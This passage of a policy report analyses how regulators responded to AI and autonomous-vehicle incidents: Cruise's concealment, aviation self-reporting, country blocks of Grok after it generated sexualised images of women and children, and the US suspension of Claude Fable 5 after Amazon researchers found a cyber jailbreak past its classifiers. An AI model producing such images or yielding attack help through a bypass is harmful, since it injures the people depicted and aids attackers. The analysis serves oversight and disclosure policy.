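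The two cases do not provide a good test of how candour affects penalties. Cruise hid its fault and lost all its driverless permits, while Waymo kept most of its business, but the cases differed in other ways. Nobody was hurt in Waymo's Burlingame incident, while the woman in Cruise's San Francisco crash suffered multiple traumatic injuries. The DMV also had more enforcement tools in 2026, when it dealt with Waymo, than in 2023, when it dealt with Cruise. Waymo had little chance to hide anything because road crews and police officers witnessed the incident.

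### Services that have no crashes to report

Harm caused by driverless cars is unusually hard to hide because crashes leave visible evidence on the road. A harmful chatbot conversation is easier to hide, since often only the user and the company have a copy. If the chance of discovery is 5% and regulators suspend 80% of the companies that report, the extra penalty for hiding must be at least 15 times the cost of the suspension to deter it. Few legislatures would set a penalty that high, and few start-ups could afford it.

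Most of the rules used to penalise Cruise also have no equivalent for AI services. NHTSA had specified what a crash report must contain, so leaving out the dragging was an offence. The CPUC could count the days for which Cruise withheld information. Some newer laws require the largest AI developers to report the most serious incidents, and the GDPR has a 72-hour rule for reporting data breaches, but in most countries a company whose chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice has no comparable duty to report it. Outsiders often have to expose such faults, as with the jailbreak report behind the US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

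Most AI services operate without a permit that a regulator could suspend. The DMV could treat Cruise's withholding of evidence as grounds for suspension in itself, because a permit holder has to let the department judge whether its cars are safe. A European data protection authority can fine a company for failing to cooperate, but to stop a chatbot it normally has to find a fault in how the service handles personal data. China's filing system is closer to a permit.

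Requiring a licence for every chatbot would be a heavy burden to impose for this advantage. A narrower law could require providers to report a short list of serious events, state exactly what each report must contain, and let the regulator suspend a service for a knowingly false report. Cruise broke rules of this kind, so they don't guarantee honesty, but they did give the authorities a written record to check against the video.

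### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have long tried to learn about mistakes by promising not to punish people who report them. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names before passing the reports on. The FAA will generally not fine someone or suspend their licence over an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. NASA cannot punish anyone, which makes the promise easier to believe.

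Denmark's air traffic controllers rarely reported their own errors until a 2001 law made such reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. In the first year, the country's air traffic service received about 980 reports. Most were of kinds that controllers had hardly ever reported before, so the fairest comparison is for reports of aircraft coming too close together, which rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Controllers are unlikely to have suddenly become careless, so they had probably been leaving at least half of these incidents unreported. The figures don't show that flying became safer as a result.

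The FAA makes a similar offer to airlines. An airline can normally avoid a fine if it discloses a violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it at once and agrees on a lasting fix. This went wrong in 2007, when Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown dozens of aircraft without required checks for cracks, and a local FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for days. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine the next year and later settled for $7.5 million.

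None of these programmes would have protected Cruise after the collision, because they exclude accidents and are meant for the errors that precede them. An equivalent for AI would cover an engineer who finds that a safeguard fails in testing, or a company that notices a dangerous pattern in its logs before anyone is hurt. It would need a body other than the regulator to receive the reports. Given the Southwest case, it would also need a rule that protection ends if the company does not fix the fault.

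## Grok in January 2026: blocked in some countries, investigated in others

Protecting people who report faults helps most when only insiders know about the fault. In January 2026 anyone on X, Elon Musk's social network, could see what was wrong with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. In late December X had launched a feature that let users alter photographs by asking Grok. Users soon found that Grok would undress the people in the photographs, mostly women and girls, and its account on X posted the results publicly.

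By early January Grok was making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Euronews (2026). LexisNexis (2026) reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok made three million within days. At the hourly rate, three million would have taken nearly 19 days, so the two estimates probably count different things. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. PoliticsHome reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that Grok appeared to have made.

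### Four weeks of responses

| Date (2026) | What the authorities did | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Malaysia sends its first notice | Threatens users who make illegal content, at about this time |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asks X to explain by 9 January | |
| 7 January | Indonesia announces an investigation | Replies to Malaysia |
| 8 January | Malaysia sends a second notice; the European Commission orders X to keep documents | |
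| 9 January | A British minister raises the possibility of a block, at about this time | Replies again to Malaysia; limits the image tool to paying users, at about this time |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | South Korea orders protections for young people | |
| 15 January | | Announces that Grok will not edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing |
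| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia begins restoring access | |

Before restricting access to Grok, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent X two notices requiring technical controls and better moderation. X's responses relied largely on users to report bad images, and the MCMC concluded that this did too little to address the system's design, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026).

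Indonesia gave X less time, and its communications ministry blocked Grok three days after announcing an investigation. The ministry also required X to explain the harm. It relied on a 2020 regulation that bars online services from containing or spreading prohibited content (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to restrict Grok over the images (Nusca, *Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily restrict Grok*, 2026). The Philippines also blocked it for a few days in mid-January.

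South Korea's Media and Communications Commission left Grok running but ordered X to protect young people from harmful content on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Media and Communications Commission ordered X to establish safety measures* (2026). As its first step, the European Commission told X to preserve all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, which secured evidence without restricting the service or opening a formal case (The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*).

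### How the blocks ended

Malaysia's block lasted 12 days. X's representatives met the MCMC and the communications ministry on 21 January, and two days later the MCMC restored access. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, quoted the MCMC's statement that X "has confirmed" that the required measures were in place. The MCMC promised to keep monitoring the service.

Indonesia kept Grok offline for at least 22 days. X wrote to the minister promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, stricter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents. The ministry accepted the letter as "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said it might block Grok again, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

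Both governments thus relied largely on X's assurances when they restored the service, and X's fixes were incomplete. In January, Politico reported that the changes did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities on Grok's own website, and guides to bypassing Grok's restrictions circulated openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

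If Politico was right, X first fixed the publicly visible part of the service. Ofcom, Malaysia and Indonesia had all reacted to public posts, so a company that considers only its own interests could conclude that it should keep harmful output out of public view.

xAI does report child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports. But the centre said that more than 90% of xAI's reports were useless because they lacked key information, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Reporting of this kind may satisfy a legal duty without helping anyone to stop the harm.

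### Whether the blocks caused the changes

X made its main change four or five days after the blocks began, so the blocks may have prompted it. The new restriction applied to all users, including paying ones, according to Euronews' *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (2026). If X had been responding just to Indonesia and Malaysia, it could have switched off photo editing only there. But a single rule for everyone may have been easier, so the restriction's scope is weak evidence that the blocks didn't prompt it.

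The earlier change is more informative because X limited the tool to paying users before either country blocked it. Public anger, the regulators' questions or both must therefore have been enough to produce a first concession, though a poor one. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called it an insult that Grok would still make sexualised images for anyone willing to pay. She reminded xAI that British law allows services to be blocked and promised Ofcom her full support if it used that power (North Edinburgh News' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*). The restriction X announced on 15 January closed the gap she had complained about.

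Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* reproduces a news report that X "changed tack under pressure from European regulators". The money at stake supports this explanation. If Indonesia and Malaysia each provided 1% of X's revenue, blocks of 22 and 12 days would have cost X at most about 0.09% of a year's revenue, since they did not stop all its business there. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue, so a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost X more on average than both blocks combined.

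The app stores could have done even more damage. On 9 January, three US senators publicly asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, which would have stopped new downloads nearly everywhere at once. Payment firms also had a reason to worry once X put the tool behind a subscription, because they were then processing payments for it. Private pressure from these companies would fit the timing as well as the blocks do, and X would have had little reason to mention it.

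The blocks probably contributed to X's retreat, but they were not the main cause. X was already retreating when they came, though they made it harder to argue that a limit on free users had solved the problem. X had a reason to resist, since Musk had praised the rise in its user numbers during the wave of images. Virginia, which sued SpaceX, xAI's new owner, in November 2026, alleges that the company saw the weak safeguards as an opportunity for profit.

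### Whether the authorities could have restricted only the images

Users in Indonesia and Malaysia lost the whole chatbot because of one feature. Whether the authorities could have blocked only that feature depends on who carries out the order. An internet provider can block Grok's website and app, but it sees only encrypted traffic to X, so it cannot pick out Grok there or tell a request to undress somebody from any other request. The authorities could therefore block Grok's own site and app, or all of X, but they needed X's help to remove Grok from the social network or turn off one feature.

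X could restrict the feature and did so twice within a week, first limiting who could use it and then what they could ask for. The second restriction depends on a filter recognising forbidden requests, and the guides that Wired found show how users get around such filters. Turning off all editing of uploaded photographs in one country would have been cruder but more reliable. People would have lost harmless edits too, but kept the rest of the chatbot. An official with an ordinary account could have checked within minutes that X had obeyed.

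Malaysia came close to this approach. It gave X eight days and two notices, and X offered little. That makes its block easier to defend as necessary than the Garante's order against ChatGPT, which came without warning. An explicit demand to turn off photo editing within 48 hours might have worked better than a general request for controls, but the MCMC could reasonably doubt that after reading X's replies. Indonesia's block is harder to defend as necessary because it waited only three days, though at 6,700 images an hour Grok would have made nearly half a million worldwide in that time.

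Both blocks became harder to justify after 15 January, because X had announced a restriction on the images that Malaysia and Indonesia objected to. Malaysia still kept Grok offline for another eight days and Indonesia for another 17. The restriction had gaps, which justified continued caution about images but not about text. X was cooperating by then, so the authorities could have restored the chatbot with image editing disabled until they had tested the restriction.

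The blocks also protected fewer people than they seemed to. X stayed open, so Malaysians could still see images that users abroad had made, and, as with Clothoff, a national order could not stop people elsewhere from uploading photographs of local women. Users probably lost little too, since most could switch to another chatbot, though subscribers had paid for Grok. Still, losing Grok for a few weeks is a modest loss compared with the harm of sexual images of children.

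### The European and British investigations since January

Ofcom gathered evidence for months. In February and March it ran what it called a behavioural audit, examining X and Grok with accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes access pornography on X, which X corrected immediately. On 14 October Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding, to concentrate on X's duties concerning illegal content. Ofcom has promised a further update by the end of the year, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If Ofcom believes that X broke the law, it must publish a provisional decision and let X respond before it can impose a fine.

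The investigation does not cover Grok's website and app. British online safety law applies to images that users share with each other, and to search results and pornography. It does not generally apply to pictures that a chatbot makes for one person, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February. So Grok's app could produce images that would bring X under investigation if somebody posted them on X.

Ofcom also could not have acted as Indonesia did, because it has to ask a court for a block and can begin that process only while a company is still breaking its duties. X's quick changes therefore reduced the risk of a British block. This rule gives companies a good reason to stop harm early but does little to deter them from causing it. In a letter to a House of Lords committee in October, Ofcom's online safety director suggested a new power to make companies take interim action in urgent cases (Griffiths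 (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). With suitable limits, this power could let Ofcom have a single feature switched off while it investigates.

The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". According to DW, the Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and, after repeated violations, block it in the EU. On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still described the outcome as open.

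The Commission has decided other cases this year, including one in which it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million. But its earlier €120 million fine on X, for misleading verification badges and other breaches, followed a two-year investigation. X is contesting the fine in court, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Vergnolle thinks American pressure could affect how firmly the Commission acts on Grok.

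Meanwhile, EU legislators have added a rule aimed at the feature itself. Kitson (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that since 2 December 2026, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against generating child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

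### What a small market can achieve

After nearly eleven months, neither the British nor the European investigation has produced a finding about the images. Indonesia and Malaysia obtained written or spoken commitments within about three weeks. They could act fast because their ministries and regulators needed no court order. Losing the chatbot and displeasing X were also unlikely to hurt them much.

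The two countries that blocked Grok did not lead the larger markets. Malaysia sent X its first notice two days before Ofcom wrote to the company, but Ofcom was already pressing X for answers when the blocks began, and neither Britain nor the EU went on to block Grok. The small markets more likely benefited from pressure from the larger ones, because X changed its product for everybody. A small country that relies on this may be disappointed when its complaint is about something Britain and the EU do not care about.

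Small countries could do better by acting together, because a company complies when e × V exceeds C, as the DeepSeek section explains. Suppose removing a feature would cost a company 3% of its yearly revenue and each of several countries provides 1%. The company will keep the feature if it loses one of these markets for one or even two years. If four countries block it together for a year, it would lose 4% and should give way. Indonesia and Malaysia acted a day apart but negotiated separately, and Malaysia let Grok return while Indonesia was still waiting for an acceptable promise. If they had agreed on common conditions and a common test, X would have had to satisfy both countries before returning to either one.

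## The United States and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, released the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, could cut off Grok only for people in their own countries. Mythos 5 returned for some American organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for the public on 1 July.

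Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards, the most important of which were classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

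### From a phone call to a shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, citing The Washington Post. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls.

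The trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to provide information useful in a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

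On Friday 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. Lutnick required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He warned of criminal and civil penalties.

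Formally, Americans could keep using both models. But US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The ban therefore also covered foreign staff at American companies who lacked permanent residence, including engineers at Anthropic.

### Two accounts of the same day

The government and Anthropic disagree about much of what happened before the letter. The government's version below comes from a post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, which Nolan (2026) summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, and from officials and others quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's version comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and from people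 close to the company who spoke to Axios, Fox Business and Freifeld at Reuters.

| | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Officials made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new executive order on AI | The government helped to test the model and approved its release, or at least did not object |
| What the researchers found | A workaround that opened the underlying model's full cyber abilities | A narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find |
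| What officials asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take the models down within 90 minutes, because of an unspecified national security threat |
| How the company answered | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused | Executives were in touch within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything |

Three officials said the administration had spent a frantic day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Cai and Haslett also reported that Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

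This suggests both sides may be describing the same calls truthfully. Officials who wanted the model gone that afternoon could easily have heard a request for more information as a refusal. Developers can hardly train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model in that time was in practice a demand to withdraw it. The sides also disagree about how long they talked. An official told Axios that the conversations took hours early on Friday, while Anthropic's source said the 90-minute ultimatum came at 1 p.m., a little over four hours before the letter.

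### How dangerous the bypass was

The government had reason to take any bypass seriously. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, and a classifier that fails on one kind of prompt might fail on others. If a hostile intelligence service had found a broader bypass, it could have collected software flaws for days, and no later action could have taken that knowledge back. Freifeld reported that Lutnick gave a related reason, an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Cai and Haslett reported that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

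The administration may have had other information. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already gained access. It was unclear why they suspected this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Anthropic's case rests on a comparison with weaker models. After the shutdown it tested several of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same software flaws. In one instance Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail Anthropic left out of its 12 June statement. Every model it tested could write such code too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests suggest that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not especially dangerous. They can't prove that the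 same technique would never have produced anything worse, although Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

Most outside assessments favoured Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic had shared with her and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than a hundred security and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Many worked for companies that wanted to use the models, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also knew what attackers could already do without Fable 5.

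Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, pointed to the same centre when members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the government's technical case for the order was weak, unless it depended on unpublished intelligence.

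The bypass also doesn't explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which lacked many of Fable 5's safeguards by design and went only to selected organisations. The concern there must have been who had access, which fits the dispute over the South Korean company. Lutnick thus seems to have used one order for two problems, a weak safeguard and a customer list that officials didn't trust.

### The legal basis

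Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes extending export controls to AI models and to access to them as unprecedented.

The rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. His ban was broader and also covered civilians in countries such as Denmark. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether either one gave him the authority to impose the ban.

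The rules on foreign nationals inside the United States restrict the "release" of technology, but a person who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its source code or its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay considers this argument a stretch because the rules do not treat sharing a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct that code.

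The legal technology company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Any company in its position would probably do the same, since a lawsuit takes months and disobeying the order can bring criminal penalties.

Kessler told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for such letters. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for ordinary export licences. The Commerce Department could therefore withdraw a model from all users with less interagency review than it needed to consider a single licence.

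### What the government obtained

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, and he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

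The Commerce Department published no list of what Anthropic had to do, whereas the Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT. The results below come from Anthropic's own announcements.

| What changed | What existed before |
|---|---|
| A new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases | Classifiers that Anthropic had deliberately set to block many harmless requests as well |
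| Government partners get expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff working beside the testers | Nearly two years of testing before release |
| Anthropic promises to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its fixes for testing | No common standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough for officials to act |
| A draft scale grades the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 | No industry-wide scale |
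| Anyone can report a possible cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 through the security platform HackerOne | A programme for biological and similar dangers that required confidentiality agreements |

The classifier is the clearest direct result of the suspension, since it blocks exactly what Amazon reported. The expanded access is partly due to the executive order of 2 June, which had already invited companies to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had been working with officials on that approach for weeks. The suspension probably led Anthropic to promise more, and sooner, than it otherwise would have.

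Anthropic drafted the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the bypass that led to the order would apparently be classed this way. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result, so the scale needs to be treated with more caution.

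The principle is still sound. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the think tank CNAS published while Fable 5 was offline, proposes a similar test and also recommends considering whether the content is already available elsewhere. But under the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce the attack, try it on other companies' models and judge the risk. A shared scale would be much more useful to a regulator if the regulator did the grading.

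### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. The losses fell mostly on the people who had adopted it fastest. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws in their systems before attackers did, and that the restriction left them less time to do so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that business software that switches automatically to the newest model could have stopped working without its owner knowing why.

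The average loss will be harder to estimate than the loss from Italy's ChatGPT ban, because no country kept Fable 5 and could serve as a comparison. Researchers could compare early adopters with other users, but people who adopt a model within three days are not typical.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier, which stayed in place after the suspension ended, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, though it gave no figure. If the classifier wrongly flags one extra request in 500, a programmer who makes 100 a day would have about one more flagged each week. Anthropic sends flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so most programmers would get a slightly worse answer rather than none. The extra flags are likely to affect security staff more, because their ordinary work looks most like an attack. Some had complained that Fable 5 blocked too much even before the order.

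Customers abroad also learned that an American official could remove a tool they relied on without consulting their governments. French and British politicians called for AI that foreign governments can't switch off. In *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Hengesbaugh advised multinational companies to plan for a model to disappear and to consider using several models in parallel, while conceding that this could be costly and inefficient. As with the share prices of Italian companies in 2023, the fear of further orders may cost more than the order itself.

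Anthropic had raised $65 billion in its latest funding round, so it was in no danger of running out of cash. But it was preparing to go public. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company listed government action among the risks in its prospectus.

### Whether testers will keep reporting

Amazon acted responsibly in telling the developer first. Yet because of its report, Amazon's own customers and staff lost access to the model. The report also harmed the developer, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their employer had "snitched". The next partner to find a fault may well tell only the developer. This does no harm if the developer repairs the fault, but if it doesn't, officials will not hear about it.

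Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could also discourage developers from being transparent with the government. An anonymous cyber lawyer asked Bloomberg Government why a company would cooperate with government testing if it thought the results were inaccurate and the consequences so severe. Under the concealment condition from the first section, developers have more reason to stay silent when a report is likely to lead to suspension. Anthropic had been open about the risk, saying at launch that people would find jailbreaks, but both models were still suspended within four days.

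The government's supporters draw a different lesson. A source familiar with official thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. On this view, officials punished Anthropic for how it responded, and companies can avoid a suspension by acting quickly when officials call. That may well deter slow responses, but it deters faults only if companies know in advance which ones will prompt a call, and in June they had no way to know.

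There has been little evidence since then. In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compared how the leading companies treat outside reports. Anthropic's new cyber programme pays nothing, but it is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. For chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, Anthropic still ran a closed programme whose participants needed permission to disclose even repaired faults. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who test models themselves, attribute the difference to external pressure rather than to the severity of the risk.

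Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper had sent SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

A small calculation shows why one company might open its doors while others keep theirs shut. Let B be the value of an early warning from outside testers, S the cost of a suspension, r₁ the chance that a finding leads to a suspension when the company has a reporting channel, and r₀ the chance when it has none. A channel is worth opening if

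B > (r₁ − r₀) × S.

Suppose S is 10 and B is 0.5. A company whose partners telephone cabinet members might face an r₀ of 0.2, because testers without a channel would go to officials. If a channel allows quick repairs that cut the risk to 0.1, it reduces the company's expected loss by 1, even before counting the early warning. For a company whose testers would otherwise give up, r₀ might be only 0.02. A channel that raises the risk to 0.1 adds 0.8 to that company's expected loss, more than the 0.5 the warning is worth, so the company keeps the channel closed. Anthropic's choice to open a channel for cyber reports, the one subject on which officials had acted, is consistent with this.

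A channel alone would not have prevented the June order, though, because Amazon did tell Anthropic about the finding. The two companies lacked an agreed way to decide how serious it was and how long Anthropic had to act on it.

It is harder to tell whether companies now search for faults more thoroughly before release. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had already doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break them. The clearest change is in government testing. Axios reported that OpenAI also put a model through government reviews that month and called them unsustainable. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. That threat makes the programme voluntary in name only, but the programme may lead officials to find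 more faults before the public does.

No published data seem to show whether outsiders have reported more or fewer jailbreaks since June. The number of reports Anthropic receives through HackerOne, and how many of the reported jailbreaks it fixes, would be a useful start on measuring this.

### Notice, reasons and narrower options

Fear of a cyberattack could justify acting within a day, and officials did make a request before issuing the order. The order's scope is much harder to defend. Anthropic can adjust its classifiers to block more requests, though they then also refuse more harmless ones. Officials could have asked it to block nearly all security work on Fable 5 until it had a repair, while people kept using the model for everything else. This restriction might not have stopped a technique that was already getting past the classifiers, but engineers could have tested it on Amazon's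 examples within hours. Anthropic doesn't appear to have publicly offered this restriction either.

Mythos 5 needed a different remedy. Officials could have had Anthropic remove the organisations they distrusted from the access list, as it had done with a telecoms company at their request some weeks earlier. Lutnick's decision on 26 June to let approved organisations return was close to this, and it did not obviously require two weeks. He could also have exempted Anthropic's foreign engineers from the start, since the company needed its staff to repair the model.

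Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but according to Anthropic he gave no specific details, and the company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent him twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what technical evaluations the decision was based on, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but said the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

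An appeal was unlikely to help Anthropic. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so the company could mainly argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law, a position it later developed in a draft bill.

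The House members also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. In the first week, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The government eventually accepted a classifier that almost always blocks one technique. If it had set that condition on 12 June, with a deadline of two or three weeks, Anthropic could have started the repair that evening.

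## Fines and consent decrees in practice

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with one letter. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no comparable power and usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in general terms, but the commission can seek a penalty only if a company has also broken a more specific rule, violated an existing order, or knowingly done something the FTC had already condemned in another case. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* describes the last of these routes.

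A company often pays nothing when it signs a consent order, but each later breach can cost it up to $53,088, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*. If every user counted as a separate breach, a chatbot with 100,000 users would face a maximum penalty of $5.3 billion. Actual penalties are far smaller, but a company under an order has much more to lose from a second offence than from its first.

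### Everalbum and the deletion of models

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. From July 2018 it told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they opted in, but most users could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop software that it sold to businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

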